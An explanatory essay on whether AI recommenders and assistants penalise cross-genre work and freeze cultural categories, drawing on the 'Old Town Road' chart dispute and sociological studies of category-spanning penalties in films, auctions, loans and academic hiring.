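# Can AI Recommenders and Assistants Lock Culture into Existing Categories?

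## The claim and the terms it depends on

Much cultural work now reaches people through recommenders and AI assistants. A recommender is a system that predicts what each user will choose and ranks items accordingly. An assistant is a chatbot or writing tool built on a large language model. Both learn from records of earlier work and choices, and people have already sorted most of that work into genres, fields and types. The fear is that these systems disadvantage work that fits no single category, make culture more uniform, and so preserve the categories they learned from.

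### One song, several genres

In December 2018 Lil Nas X, a 19-year-old rapper from Atlanta, released "Old Town Road", a song with a banjo, cowboy lyrics and a trap beat (trap is a style of Southern hip-hop). Levy (2019), in *Inside the 'Old Town Road' Charts Decision*, reported that Lil Nas X tagged it as country in the metadata that streaming services use. The trade magazine Billboard at first followed his tag, and the song entered its Hot Country Songs chart at number 19, but Billboard then removed it. The Washington Post's *Billboard pulls Lil Nas X’s viral ‘Old Town Road’* (2019) lists the magazine's criteria: musical composition, the artist's track record in the genre, similarity to titles already on the chart, support from radio and streaming platforms, and marketing. In one tracking week, hip-hop and R&B stations had played the song 63 times, while country stations had not played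 it. Spotify classed it as several forms of rap, but not as country.

Billboard's staff made this decision without AI. But a machine trained on past data would also have to rely on an artist's track record and a song's likeness to current hits, so the case is an example of the worry that anyone can inspect. It also shows how hard it is to explain why work that doesn't fit a category does badly. Musicology Now's *Lil Nas X, the “Old Town Road”* (2019) granted that the song was more hip-hop with country features than the reverse, but noted that white artists had stayed on the country charts with electronic beats and even rapped vocals. Billboard denied that race played a part.

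A recommender has no listening history for such a song at first, so it must rely on the tag, the sound and whatever data it has about the artist. A country tag sends the song to country listeners, and if they skip it, the skips could mean either that the song is weak or that it reached the wrong audience. As plays accumulate, the tag matters less. "Old Town Road" got its plays through a meme on the video app TikTok instead, and went on to spend 19 weeks at the top of Billboard's all-genre chart. A recommender also contributed to the song's mix of genres. Its producer, YoungKio, had never heard of Nine Inch Nails before he found the recording he sampled among YouTube's suggested videos.

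Whether an assistant forces music into existing categories depends largely on the form of the question. One prompt in *ECP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that promote entertainment, hides a track's title and artist, tells the model to reason from "what tracks of this general kind tend to be", and makes it pick one of four genres. The model would have to label a country-trap song as something else. Free text leaves room for hybrids. For example, a reference caption in *Music Flamingo* (2025), a project on language models that take audio as input, describes a Haitian track as a "Kompa-Rap" blend.

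### Four claims

People who worry about AI and cultural sameness usually have several of these in mind at once:

- **Misfit work ranks lower.** A system places a category-spanning work (one that belongs partly to two or more categories) below a comparable specialist. Testing this takes a comparison of like with like.
- **Variety falls.** The range of what a whole population makes or consumes shrinks. Testing this takes measurements at two dates, or with and without the system.
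- **Categories stop changing.** New genres no longer appear, and old ones no longer merge, split or die. This takes a long record.
- **The result is hard to reverse.** The categories persist even though better alternatives exist and somebody tries to move to them.

Only the last two together amount to lock-in, and evidence for one of the four is not evidence for the next. If misfits lose their audiences while specialists in thirty genres all keep theirs, people still hear thirty genres. Variety can also fall while fashions change quickly, because everybody changes at once. Screenshot's *why does everything look the same* gives the example of "AirSpace", the uniform look of cafés and rented flats in the 2010s, which later gave way to a different sameness. And categories that look frozen may still change if something pushes them. Within months of Billboard's decision, "The Git Up", a trap-flavoured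 song by Blanco Brown, was in the top ten of the country chart. Levy noted that Brown had a history in country music and a Nashville label that promoted the song to country radio. The category had therefore changed, but through an established route.

### What a category is

On the classical view, a category has a definition that a thing either meets or does not. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early experiments assumed this view by asking people to discover rules such as "all red triangles". Few cultural categories work like that. The psychologists Rosch and Mervis cited evidence that people can reliably rate how well a member fits their idea of a category. A robin, for instance, is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. A category's prototype is its best example, or the set of features typical of it. Typicality is how close a thing is to the prototype, and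 membership weakens gradually as typicality falls.

People disagree most about items at the boundary of a category. In the experiment behind *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged whether items belonged to categories, using 540 pairs such as apple and fruit, in two sessions. They agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers on clear members (a chair as furniture) and clear outsiders (a cucumber as furniture). They disagreed on borderline cases such as bookends, and many changed their answers between sessions. So two systems can give a hybrid song different genres without either being wrong.

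Language models can produce graded judgments as well as labels. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score how typical books were of their genres. The scores matched human judgments as closely as the best earlier methods, without the large training sets those methods needed.

Classification also affects what it classifies. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect: people who learn how others classify them may change their behaviour, and then the classification has to change to keep up. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), studied classifications built into forms, records and databases. One of their cases was apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned each person a race, and people who fitted none of the official types had to adapt their lives to the race on record. Musicians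 and record companies can also react to the way songs are labelled. Danny Kang, a music manager, told Rolling Stone that Lil Nas X had listed the track as country to gain traction. Lil Nas X maintained that it leaned toward country.

Feeds are a present-day example of looping. In an interview for *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'* (Mineo, 2026), Emily Weinstein of Harvard described teenagers whose interests and identities come back to them distorted, as in "fun house mirrors". Griffith Review's *Being and becoming predictable* argues that people align themselves with the micro-identities a feed offers, the many styles with names ending in "-core", and so become easier targets for advertisers. Both accounts rest on observation and argument, without measurements. They also fit poorly with the idea that categories freeze, since a new "-core" is coined every few weeks. Looping can stabilise a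 category or keep it changing, and data are needed to tell which happens.

### How the systems predict

A recommender can start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a song. Most cells are empty because each user has heard only a small share of the songs. Training gives every user and every item a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts the numbers until each user's list matches the lists of the items that user chose. The system uses the degree of match to predict the empty cells, then shows each user the items with the highest predictions. It adds what users do next to the table for the next round of training, which creates a feedback loop.

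In a toy example with two numbers per list, a pure country song is at (1, 0), a pure rap song at (0, 1) and a hybrid at (0.71, 0.71). The match score between a listener and a song is found by multiplying the numbers in each position and adding the results. For a listener at (1, 0), who plays only country, the country song scores 1, the hybrid 0.71 and the rap song 0. For a listener who plays only rap, the country and rap scores are swapped. With hundreds of pure songs in the catalogue, the hybrid appears on neither listener's first screen. But for a listener at (0.71, 0.71), who likes both genres, the hybrid scores 1 and each pure song 0.71. Whether misfit work ranks lower therefore depends on how many people have mixed tastes and whether the system has identified them.

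Real embeddings have many more numbers, and none of them has a name, which is the main difference from an explicit label. Somebody chose the word used as a label. It usually either applies or doesn't, and an artist can dispute it, as Lil Nas X did. A position in an embedding is a matter of degree and comes from the data the model was given. Timothy Greer, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, trained three genre models on 190,165 segments of 5,304 pop songs. *AI Predicts Musical Genre by Identifying Surprising Patterns in Hit Songs* (Dawson, 2019) reports that the lyrics-only model classed "Old Town Road" as country, the chords-only model classed it as rock, and the model that used both classed it as pop.

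Systems that learn categories can also misclassify some of them more often than others. In *It's Only Words And Words Are All I Have*, Barman et al. (2019) gave each genre a vector based on lyrics and assigned every song to the nearest one. Rap was the easiest genre to place because of its distinctive vocabulary, and folk was the hardest. About 16% of folk songs were classified as religious, while a much smaller share of religious songs were classified as folk. A catalogue sorted this way would undercount folk songs, even if no one intended it.

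Language models learn by prediction too. Engineers adjust the model on a very large body of text so that, at each point, it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. To predict well, the model must still give rare continuations some probability, so this training does not by itself erase the unusual. Narrowing can come later. Post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant, often uses human preferences to shift probability toward the answers that raters like. When the model then generates text, a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among possible tokens, and at zero it always takes the most probable one.

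### Measuring variety

Simpson's index, one of two measures that recur in the research, is the chance that two random draws from a mix belong to different types. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, so a film that is half Western and half comedy scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, and a pure Western scores 0.

The effective number of types is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each type's share. It is the number of equally common types that would be as varied as the actual mix. For the half-and-half film it is 2. For a film that is 90% Western and 10% comedy it is about 1.4, and Simpson's index is 0.18.

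Either measure can describe one person or a whole population, and the two levels can move in opposite directions. Suppose that three listeners each play a single genre until a recommender introduces all of them to the same pair:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | all country | half pop, half rap |
| Ben | all rap | half pop, half rap |
| Chloe | all rock | half pop, half rap |
| Simpson's index, each listener | 0 | 0.5 |
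| Simpson's index, all plays together | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Effective number, each listener | 1 | 2 |
| Effective number, all plays together | 3 | 2 |

Individual diversity has risen for every listener, but collective diversity has fallen, and country and rock have lost their only audience. A study that follows individuals and a study that pools their plays would report opposite results from the same data.

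Both measures also rely on a predefined list of types. If a database has no entry for country trap, it counts every country-trap song as rap or country, and neither measure detects the new genre. A falling index can therefore show that variety fell, but not that categories stopped changing.

### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

In *Temperature Zero for Culture*, the data scientist Lauren Leek (2026) gives the broadest recent version of the worry. She imagines a system that chooses among forty cuisines or genres, shows more of whatever people pick, and updates. Within a few dozen rounds, one option dominates. She argues that a system trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average, so the less it knows about a person, the closer its predictions stay to the general taste. The arithmetic is sound, and it does disfavour divisive work. If half of the listeners with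 a given history would rate a song 5 and half would rate it 1, the best forecast is 3, and a song that all of them would rate 3.5 ranks above it. But this is an average over people with the same history. The more that history reveals, the further the forecast can move from the general taste, so Leek's conclusion that more data does not help goes further than her premise supports.

Her evidence is mixed in the same way. She compared the food outlets on London's high streets and found that two streets picked at random share almost half of their cuisine profile, and that the streets with the fewest chains have the most distinctive profiles. This comparison covers only one point in time, so it cannot show that the streets are converging. Her figures on hit songs do cover change over time. According to the summary in Pluralistic's *Model collapse*, by the writer Cory Doctorow, the vocabulary of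 hits relative to their length has shrunk by more than a quarter since the early 1960s, while songs have come to differ more from one another. Each song became narrower while the whole set became more varied, which is the reverse of what happened to Ana, Ben and Chloe. Recommenders also cannot have caused the early part of the trend, because it began before they existed.

Writers on online forums about AI risk extend the argument to lock-in. They argue that a feed shows users more of what already engages them and less of what might challenge it, until an ideology that suppresses criticism can keep a culture from changing for a very long time. They concede that studies of recommenders and political polarisation are inconclusive. They are concerned with values and beliefs, so applying their argument to genres and fields is an analogy.

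Among the doubters, the economist Harford (2026), in *Is the modern economy a bit… samey?*, suggests that Leek may be living in a well-made filter bubble and would find plenty of variety if she stepped away from her phone's suggestions. He also questions irreversibility, arguing that companies can change an algorithm that serves them badly. The Dublin Review of Books similarly complained that the critic Kyle Chayka, in his book *Filterworld*, finds generic coffee shops everywhere because he keeps choosing places designed for people like him. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein told Mineo that he likes recommendation algorithms and worries about manipulation instead. Harford also cites an estimate of at least 10 billion distinct products and services in a city such as New York, and wonders whether the economy is more varied than ever. That figure covers only what a single city offers, so it does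 not refute Leek's complaint that one place has come to look like the next.

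## Market studies that found a penalty for spanning categories

The claim that misfit work ranks lower is older than recommenders. Sociologists have studied it since the 1990s in markets for shares, films, auctioned goods, loans and academic posts. People made all the judgments in these studies, but a recommender trained on ratings or sales learns from judgments of this kind, so the size and cause of the penalty matter.

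### Stock analysts as critics

The sociologist Ezra Zuckerman set the pattern for this research with his 1999 article "The Categorical Imperative". He treated the American stock market as a market with critics, in which firms are the products and industries are the categories. The critics are securities analysts, who study companies for investors and tend to specialise by industry. Zuckerman expected weaker demand for a firm's shares when it presented itself as part of an industry but the analysts who followed that industry did not cover it, because these specialists had not accepted its claim to belong. Using data on American firms from 1985 to 1994, he found that such firms did trade at a discount.

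A firm that makes both chemicals and food could suffer in this way without anyone disliking it, if each group of analysts leaves it to the other. The penalty would then arise because specialists screen firms before investors compare them with their rivals. The correlation may also arise because analysts skip firms with poor prospects, which lower a share price whether or not anyone writes about the firm.

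Goldfarb and Yan (2021) tried to replicate Zuckerman's study in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative* but could not reproduce two of its three sets of results. Using data that Zuckerman shared, they traced the mismatch to a coding error in the original study and to differences between analyst databases. They then re-ran the test under a wide range of plausible assumptions and on a later period, and judged that the results were not robust. The study that launched the field is therefore weak support for the discount, though the discount may still have existed. The case for a spanning penalty has to rest on later work in other markets, including a 2026 meta-analysis.

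*The Categorical Imperative Revisited* (Zuckerman, 2017) also takes a more conditional position than the word "imperative" suggests. It describes categories as a useful tool for sorting and screening possible exchanges. How strongly they constrain behavior depends on what the audience is trying to achieve and on how easily people can try unconventional things and learn from them.

### Films in several genres

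Films are more relevant to the question of culture, and the evidence on them is better. In *Multiple category memberships in markets*, Hsu, Hannan and Kocak (2009) analysed 398 films that opened in American cinemas in 2002 and 2003. Studios prefer to hint at a film's genre, so the researchers took genres from three websites, the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), Showbizdata and Rotten Tomatoes. The sites recognised 17 genres between them. A film's membership in a genre was the share of the three sites that listed it there. The researchers scaled each film's memberships to add up to 1, then used them to calculate Simpson's index, which they called niche width.

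A film that all three sites call a Western and one site also calls a comedy has memberships of 1 and 1/3, which scale to 0.75 and 0.25. Its niche width is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. The average niche width in the sample was 0.555, with a standard deviation of 0.227. The average film belonged to slightly more than three genres, so the comparison is mostly between films that span genres less and films that span them more.

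Wider films did worse on every outcome. The last column of the table converts the coefficients into the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in width, controlling for genre.

| Outcome | Coefficient without genre controls | Coefficient with genre controls | One standard deviation wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive reviews from top critics | −0.95 | −1.46 | from 49% to about 41% |
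| Average rating from all critics, out of 10 | −0.71 | −1.05 | 0.24 points lower |
| Average rating from IMDb users, out of 10 | −0.60 | −0.95 | 0.22 points lower |
| US box-office gross (natural logarithm) | −0.83 | −2.10 | about 38% lower |

For the gross, the calculation is 2.10 × 0.227 = 0.477, and e^−0.477 is 0.62, a fall of 38%. This estimate is not very precise, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 52%. Spanning genres was also associated with slightly lower ratings from critics, but that effect is only just distinguishable from zero and is small compared with the standard deviation of films' average ratings, 1.41 points.

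All four effects grew when Hsu and colleagues controlled for how far each film belonged to each of the 17 genres. They suggest that some spanning films beat specialists in unpopular genres because one of the genres they span is popular. If so, a comparison without these controls hides part of the penalty, and how well a hybrid does depends on which genres it combines as well as on its being a hybrid.

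The regressions also controlled for budget, number of opening cinemas, the drawing power of the stars and director, whether the film was a sequel, its distributor, and how many competing films shared its genres. They could not control for the film's quality, and a muddled script might lead to both bad reviews and labels from several genres.

Niche width has a related weakness, because it rises when sites disagree about a film's genre as well as when a film blends genres. If the three sites each give a film a single, different genre, its width is 0.67, although no site considers it a hybrid. The measure also depends on which mixtures already count as genres. Rotten Tomatoes had a category for romantic comedy, but the other two sites did not, so the researchers counted those films as romance plus comedy. They noted that if audiences accept romantic comedy as a genre, the study understates the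 penalty for spanning. In that case, a former mixture has become a category, which would be unexpected if the penalty on mixtures were permanent.

An earlier study, *Jacks of all trades and masters of none* (Hsu, 2006), found that American films from 2000 to 2003 drew larger audiences when they were aimed at more genres, but those audiences liked them less. Hsu attributed this trade-off to people having trouble making sense of multi-genre films, which therefore fitted their tastes poorly. The lower appeal agrees with the later paper, but the larger audiences are hard to reconcile with a 38% lower gross, since gross depends on how many people buy tickets.

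The conditions that Hsu set for her prediction may explain part of the gap between the two papers. First, large producers must not gain so much from economies of scale that size outweighs the disadvantage of breadth. Second, the categories must differ enough that spanning them takes effort, but not clash so badly that audiences reject the mixture outright. Third, people must give their attention before they evaluate. If reviews and word of mouth reach them first, low appeal also shrinks the audience. Box-office takings may reflect that shrinkage because they accumulate over a film's run, while word spreads. The two papers' different measures and controls could also explain the gap. The third condition matters for recommenders because a system that ranks films by predicted rating shows a film to fewer new viewers if earlier viewers disliked it. The wider reach that Hsu found could then disappear.

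### Confused audiences or overstretched sellers

Sociologists had two rival explanations for results like these. One was that audiences use categories to make sense of what is on offer, and ignore or mark down whatever fits poorly. The other was that producers who work in several categories spread their time and skill too thin and do worse work in each. If work that spans categories is worse, a recommender that ranks it lower is correctly predicting quality. If audiences are only confused, the recommender repeats a mistake that a better description of the work might have corrected.

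Hsu and colleagues combined both explanations in one theory. To appeal to a category's audience, an offering needs to look like a member of the category, and its producer needs to put effort into reaching that audience. The theory treats membership and effort as fixed totals, so more in one category means less in another. A comic Western that viewers regard as half Western and half comedy has a membership of 0.5 in each category, while a pure Western or a pure comedy has a membership of 1 in its own. As long as every category contains at least one full specialist, the hybrid loses to a specialist in each of them.

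The country-rap song in the toy embedding lost in the same way, except among listeners who liked both genres. Hsu and colleagues leave differences of taste within an audience out of their theory, so it describes a market in which nobody particularly wants a mixture. They call these differences perhaps the most important thing to add.

The researchers studied the producer side on the auction site eBay, where sellers choose their own categories. They analyzed 1,444 auctions that ended on 31 August 2001 in 23 categories, including US coins, dolls, model trains, Elvis memorabilia and "weird stuff". Half of the auctions ended in a sale. Sellers who listed items in two or more categories that day had 44% lower odds of a sale (coefficient −0.575; e^−0.575 ≈ 0.56). For an item that would otherwise have had an even chance of selling, this lowers the probability from 50% to about 36%. Sellers who had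 listed in several categories over the previous 17 months had 41% lower odds, on top of any effect of their current listings. These sellers tended to have higher feedback scores from past buyers, and the analysis controlled for those scores.

Listing titles gave some evidence of how well sellers served each category. Coin collectors learn more from "1882–CC GSA Morgan Dollar MS64 (PIC)" than from a title ending in "NICE". Sellers who were active in several categories that day had 59% lower odds of using a category's acronyms and 69% lower odds of stating an item's quality. This supports the producer-side explanation. However, poor titles accounted for little of the lost sales. Stating the quality did raise the odds of a sale, but adding both title features to the model moved the coefficient on current spanning only from −0.575 to −0.539. The remaining penalty could come from unmeasured factors,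 such as the full descriptions, or from how buyers saw the seller.

The researchers used sellers' past spanning to examine how buyers responded. Having sold in several categories before does not divide a seller's attention now, and on average it had no significant effect on the quality of titles. But buyers could see that history in the feedback records. If they cared about a seller's identity, a mixed history should hurt most in categories where enthusiasts gather. The researchers measured the presence of enthusiasts by the share of bidders whose usernames referred to the category, such as "elvis*fan" or "trainman1".

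The penalty for a mixed history followed that pattern closely. In a category with no such usernames, the estimated penalty was about zero. At the average share, 8%, a mixed history meant about 40% lower odds of a sale, and at the highest share, 20%, about 72% lower. The pattern held after controlling for the seller's number of past sales and repeat buyers in the category. Selling in several categories on the same day also hurt sales, but this effect didn't clearly depend on the usernames. The simplest reading is that divided attention reduces sales in every category, while a mixed history reduces them where buyers want a seller who belongs to their group.

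The separation is not clean, because sellers with mixed histories also used fewer acronyms in the enthusiasts' categories and may have served those buyers worse in ways that controls for experience did not capture. Acronyms had no detectable effect on sales, which weakens this objection, but other signs of poor service could have had one. A more basic limit for questions about culture is that the sellers spanned categories but their goods did not. Someone who sells both dolls and coins is still selling items that each fit one category. The auctions are therefore some evidence of how buyers treat a musician who releases both country and rap albums, but much weaker evidence of how they treat a country-rap song.

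### Lenders and the same borrowers

Better evidence on perception requires a case where buyers' perceptions change but quality does not. Leung and Sharkey (2014), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, found one in a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can use as if they had. It took place on Prosper, a site where individuals asked for loans and strangers bid to fund them. Lenders did not know who the borrowers were, but they saw part of each borrower's credit history, and borrowers could join groups that other members had created.

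Leung and Sharkey used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how two groups change over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the funding rate rises from 30% to 36% for borrowers who span categories and from 40% to 41% for specialists. The first group gains 6 points and the second gains 1, so the estimated effect of the change is 5 points. A lasting difference in quality between the groups cannot explain this result because it is present both before and after, and neither can a sitewide rise in lending, because it lifts both groups. Leung and Sharkey also matched the borrowers they compared, which makes it more plausible that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

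They concluded that lenders view category spanning negatively, and that this can lower a borrower's value in the market even when underlying quality does not differ. The film and auction data could not establish this, because hybrids and specialists in those markets may have differed in unrecorded ways. The method still depends on the assumption of parallel movement, which no one can check directly. The result shows that perception alone can produce a penalty, but not how much of the penalty for films comes from perception. Lenders want to be repaid, so they may be warier of an unclear profile than someone choosing a film.

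"Perception" also covers two different reactions. A buyer may be unable to place the offering and move on, or may understand the profile but infer that a person who does several things is probably good at none. A 2003 study of Hollywood actors by Zuckerman and three colleagues points to the second reaction. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, novice actors benefited from being typecast in one genre because the people hiring took a narrow record as a sign of skill. Experienced actors did not benefit, since few people doubted that they could act. If the inference about skill is the main cause of the penalty, good information about quality should shrink it.

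### Professors who guard a discipline

In *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative*, Fini, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) found that the penalty was larger for candidates with stronger evidence of quality. They studied the accreditation that Italy requires of anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor at a public university. In the first round, in 2012, panels of five full professors judged candidates separately for each discipline, and a candidate needed four votes. The data cover 55,497 applications from 38,394 people in 174 disciplines. The panels approved 43% of the applications.

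The panels could see candidates' full publication records, so they had little need to guess at ability from focus. If panels use focus as a sign of skill, a strong record should reduce the penalty for working across disciplines. If multidisciplinary candidates simply confuse them, the record should make little difference. Fini and colleagues proposed a third explanation, boundary defence, which predicts that a strong record should increase the penalty. Professors on a panel decide who joins their own discipline, and an outsider with an excellent record is the most likely to win posts, money and editorships and use them to change the discipline. One panel member told the researchers, "we are the representatives of our discipline". Another worried that a multidisciplinary candidate could be "a jack of all trades with no proper research profile".

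The researchers measured a candidate's fit by the share of the candidate's articles that appeared in journals where the discipline's eligible evaluators also published. They measured the strength of the record by adding up the impact factors of the journals behind each article (an impact factor reflects how often other articles cite a journal). The model then predicted these chances of approval, where a weak or strong record lies one standard deviation below or above the mean:

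| | Poor fit with the discipline | Good fit with the discipline | Relative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak record | 21% | 31% | 32% |
| Strong record | 38% | 75% | 49% |

A strong record raised the chances of candidates who fitted poorly from 21% to 38%. It helped those who fitted well far more, so the gap between the two groups widened from 10 percentage points to 37. The penalty also rose more steeply with performance in small disciplines, in disciplines whose members published in journals that others did not use, and where the panel was more typical of its field. Boundary defence predicts all three results. The result for typical panels is the most persuasive, because officials drew four of the five panel members at random from the eligible professors. But the measure of typicality compares the panel's articles with those of all the eligible professors, so a panel tends to score higher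 when there are few of them.

The measure of fit is seriously ambiguous because it does not distinguish candidates who span disciplines from those who work entirely in another one. A chemist who has published only in chemistry journals and applies to a sociology panel would have the worst possible fit without spanning any disciplines. A brilliant record in chemistry should not help this candidate much, and enough such applicants would produce the pattern in the table even if the panels had no defensive motive. Fini and colleagues addressed this objection by counting only articles in journals central to the panel's discipline when they measured performance. The penalty still rose with performance, but the odds ratio for the rise fell from 1.35 to 1.09, where 1 would mean no rise. The two performance measures have different scales, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the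 original effect may have come from panels discounting work outside their field.

The researchers also tested whether panels penalised strong multidisciplinary candidates because their work was difficult to judge. Panels whose own members had published across more subject areas penalised these candidates less, but still penalised them, so difficulty in judging the work seems to explain only part of the effect. Candidates who resembled the panel members did better, which counts against personal rivalry as an explanation, but the measure of resemblance overlapped so heavily with the measure of fit that the researchers could not rule rivalry out. The motive is inferred from who lost the most, and where, because no one observed it directly.

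Fini and colleagues expect boundary defence only where a decision admits someone to a closed group and the judges belong to that group. They do not expect it from critics, who are outside the group and can damage their own reputations by missing a new direction. Boundary defence therefore explains the film ratings poorly, though it might help explain why Elvis collectors were cool toward sellers with mixed histories. A model trained to predict the decisions of these Italian panels would learn to give a strong record less weight when it came from outside the field, even though the model has no discipline of its own to protect.

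## Pooled and contrary evidence on the spanning penalty

Researchers have also found markets where category spanning made no difference or helped. Elizabeth Pontikes, for example, found in 2012 that venture capitalists, who fund young companies, reward the ambiguity that consumers penalise. A meta-analysis can pool the estimates from many studies and test whether features of the studies explain why their results differ.

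Ahn, Vergne and Sharkey (2026), in *When does category spanning hurt or help producers?*, pooled 25 years of research and found that, on average, spanning had no effect on how producers fared. But the results differed significantly between groups of studies, so the average describes few markets well. If spanning hurts film-makers about as much as it helps start-ups, the average is zero even though spanning affects both groups. The average also depends on which markets researchers happened to study. It still counts against a general rule that spanning hurts producers, and leaves open when it does.

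### Four conditions that make spanning costlier

Ahn and colleagues found that spanning hurts producers more under four conditions:

| Spanning hurts more when | It hurts less when | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| the category system is bounded | the system is unbounded | a shop with a fixed set of genre shelves, against a site where anyone can invent a tag |
| third parties make the link to a category | insiders make it | Billboard's staff classifying "Old Town Road", against Lil Nas X tagging it himself |
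| a single product spans categories | the producer spans them | a country-rap song, against a singer with one country album and one rap album |
| the spanning happens at once | it happens over time | a singer who releases both albums in the same month, against one who moves from country to rap over ten years |

They explain the pattern by two mechanisms, salience and control. Salience means that spanning affects people's evaluations when they notice it. Control means that producers do better when they can decide how audiences learn about their spanning. For example, Kim and Jensen showed in 2011 that by choosing the order of works in their catalogues, opera companies could appeal both to audiences who wanted typical operas and to audiences who wanted unusual ones.

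The mechanisms can work against each other. A restaurant that advertises itself as fusion makes its spanning very noticeable, but also chooses how to describe it to diners. The net effect can therefore be negative, null or positive. Ahn and colleagues predict which effect to expect in each of the 16 combinations of four two-setting conditions.

The film penalty that Hsu, Hannan and Kocak found fits this account. Three websites assigned the genres from a list of 17, and single films belonged to several genres at once, so all four conditions for harm held. Their eBay results fit less well, because past spanning lowered a seller's odds of a sale almost as much as spanning on the day, and under this account spanning over time should do less harm.

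A result from one market cannot overturn a pattern found across many studies. But the studies in the meta-analysis may differ in industry, period and measure of success, as well as in who chooses the labels. If a market switched from third-party labels to labels chosen by producers, its penalty might therefore shrink by less than the comparison between studies suggests.

### Distance between categories

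A film that is half Western and half comedy has a Simpson's index of 0.5, and so does one that is half action and half adventure, even though action-adventure films are common. A measure of the distance between genres distinguishes the two cases, and one way to estimate it is to count how often two labels occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 films are labelled action, adventure or both, and 400 of them have both labels. The overlap is 0.4. If only 20 of 1,000 films labelled comedy, thriller or both have both labels, the overlap is 0.02, and those two genres are much further apart.

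Keuschnigg and Wimmer (2017), in a study summarised by Linköping University, applied this idea to 2,971 films released in American cinemas between 1997 and 2010. Spanning lowered box-office takings and critics' ratings only for major studios' films that combined distant genres. "Ocean's Eleven" and "The Dark Knight" both mixed action, adventure and thriller, which often occur together. "Gigli", an expensive failure from 2003, mixed comedy and thriller, which rarely do. Audiences neither avoided independent films that mixed genres nor rated them lower. "Sliding Doors", for example, drew audiences despite being vaguely categorised.

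Keuschnigg and Wimmer concluded that spanning genres harms a film only when the genres are distant, the market is stable and highly institutionalised, and the film is unfamiliar. Familiarity matters because it gives viewers another way to recognise a film. A sequel, for instance, might not need a clear genre if viewers already know its characters.

These results probably explain part of the penalty that Hsu and colleagues measured. The films they studied came from the same market and period, and their measure of width treated close and distant mixtures alike. So the average penalty could come mostly from the distant mixtures.

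Measuring the distance between genres by co-occurrence is partly circular, however. If studios expect comedy-thrillers to fail, they make few of them, and the two genres then count as distant. Rarity and penalty could sustain each other in this way, which would be a small-scale version of the lock-in that people fear from AI. The cycle can also break, because each new comedy-thriller brings the genres a little closer, and enough of them would make the mixture ordinary.

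### Sharp and fuzzy genres

Categories also differ in contrast, which is how sharp their boundaries are. A genre has high contrast if most of its members belong to it fully and to little else. In *The consequences of category spanning depend on contrast* (2010), Kovács and Hannan argued that spanning fuzzy categories should bring only a small penalty, because it adds little to the confusion already there. In *Conceptual Spaces and the Consequences of Category Spanning* (2015), they argued that the penalty is most severe when the categories are both far apart and sharply bounded, and tested this on online reviews of books and restaurants.

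The spanning penalty looks less simple in research that covers only hybrids. Sverre Ubisch and Pengfei Wang studied 16,611 American films with more than one genre, released between 1912 and 2017. According to BI Norwegian Business School's *Mastering the Art of Successful Category Hybrids* (2026), they treated a film's primary genre as a header, which sets the basic expectations, and its secondary genre as a modifier. For example, "The Pianist" is a drama, which leaves a great deal open, and the modifier "war" tells viewers what sort of drama to expect. Wry, Lounsbury and Jennings (2014), in *Hybrid Vigor*, had earlier taken the header and modifier idea from cognitive psychology to explain when venture capitalists reward companies for spanning categories in carbon nanotechnology.

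Ubisch and Wang scored each genre's contrast from 0 (fuzzy) to 1 (sharp), based on how common multi-genre films were within it over a three-year window, and compared the films' audience ratings on IMDb. A sharp second genre helped ratings most when the first was fuzzy. Two sharp genres could clash and lower the ratings, and films that combined two fuzzy genres often had the lowest ratings.

The clash between sharp genres agrees with Kovács and Hannan, but the low ratings of fuzzy pairs seem to contradict them. This may be because Ubisch and Wang compared hybrids with other hybrids, while a spanning penalty is a loss relative to work that spans less. If single-genre films in fuzzy genres also rate poorly, a fuzzy pair could rank last among hybrids and still lose little by being a hybrid.

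The examples show that a film-maker would struggle to use the finding. The school's summary treats drama as broad in "The Pianist" but sharp in "Fried Green Tomatoes", which mixes drama and comedy. Both descriptions may be right, because a genre's contrast can change from one three-year window to the next, but a producer would have to know the current value. "Jurassic Park", one of the biggest hits of the 1990s, appears as an example of the weak fuzzy pairing. The causal direction is also uncertain, because whoever fills in a database may find a clear second genre more easily for a film that works.

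### Confusion after the first taste

Zuckerman, whose 1999 article started this field, replied to Kovács and Hannan in comments on the journal's website. He denied that earlier researchers had assumed that all spanning was alike. He pointed out that his own measures of coherence already reflected the distance between industries, since a firm was rated less coherent when few analysts covered both of its industries.

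His more important objection was that Kovács and Hannan attributed the penalty to confusion, although their data were ratings by people who had already read the book or eaten the meal. Confusion might stop someone from trying a Peruvian-Japanese restaurant, but it is less clear why it would make the food taste worse. Zuckerman thought they had neglected the other explanation, that audiences expect a producer who does many things to do them less well. He cited a 2013 study he wrote with Damon Phillips and Catherine Turco, in which clients in a service market marked down a puzzling combination only when it raised doubts about performance.

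*'Actual' and Perceptual Effects of Category Spanning* compares ratings that wine critics gave the same wines in blind tastings and in tastings where they knew the producer. With the blind rating held constant, wines from wineries that worked in several styles got lower ratings when critics knew who had made them. So critics who know a producer's categories may rate a wine lower even after tasting it. A suspicion that the winery lacks focus explains this more easily than confusion does, since the critics were professionals judging wine they had in front of them. This favours Zuckerman's view, though the ratings don't show what the critics were thinking.

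### Searching by category or by description

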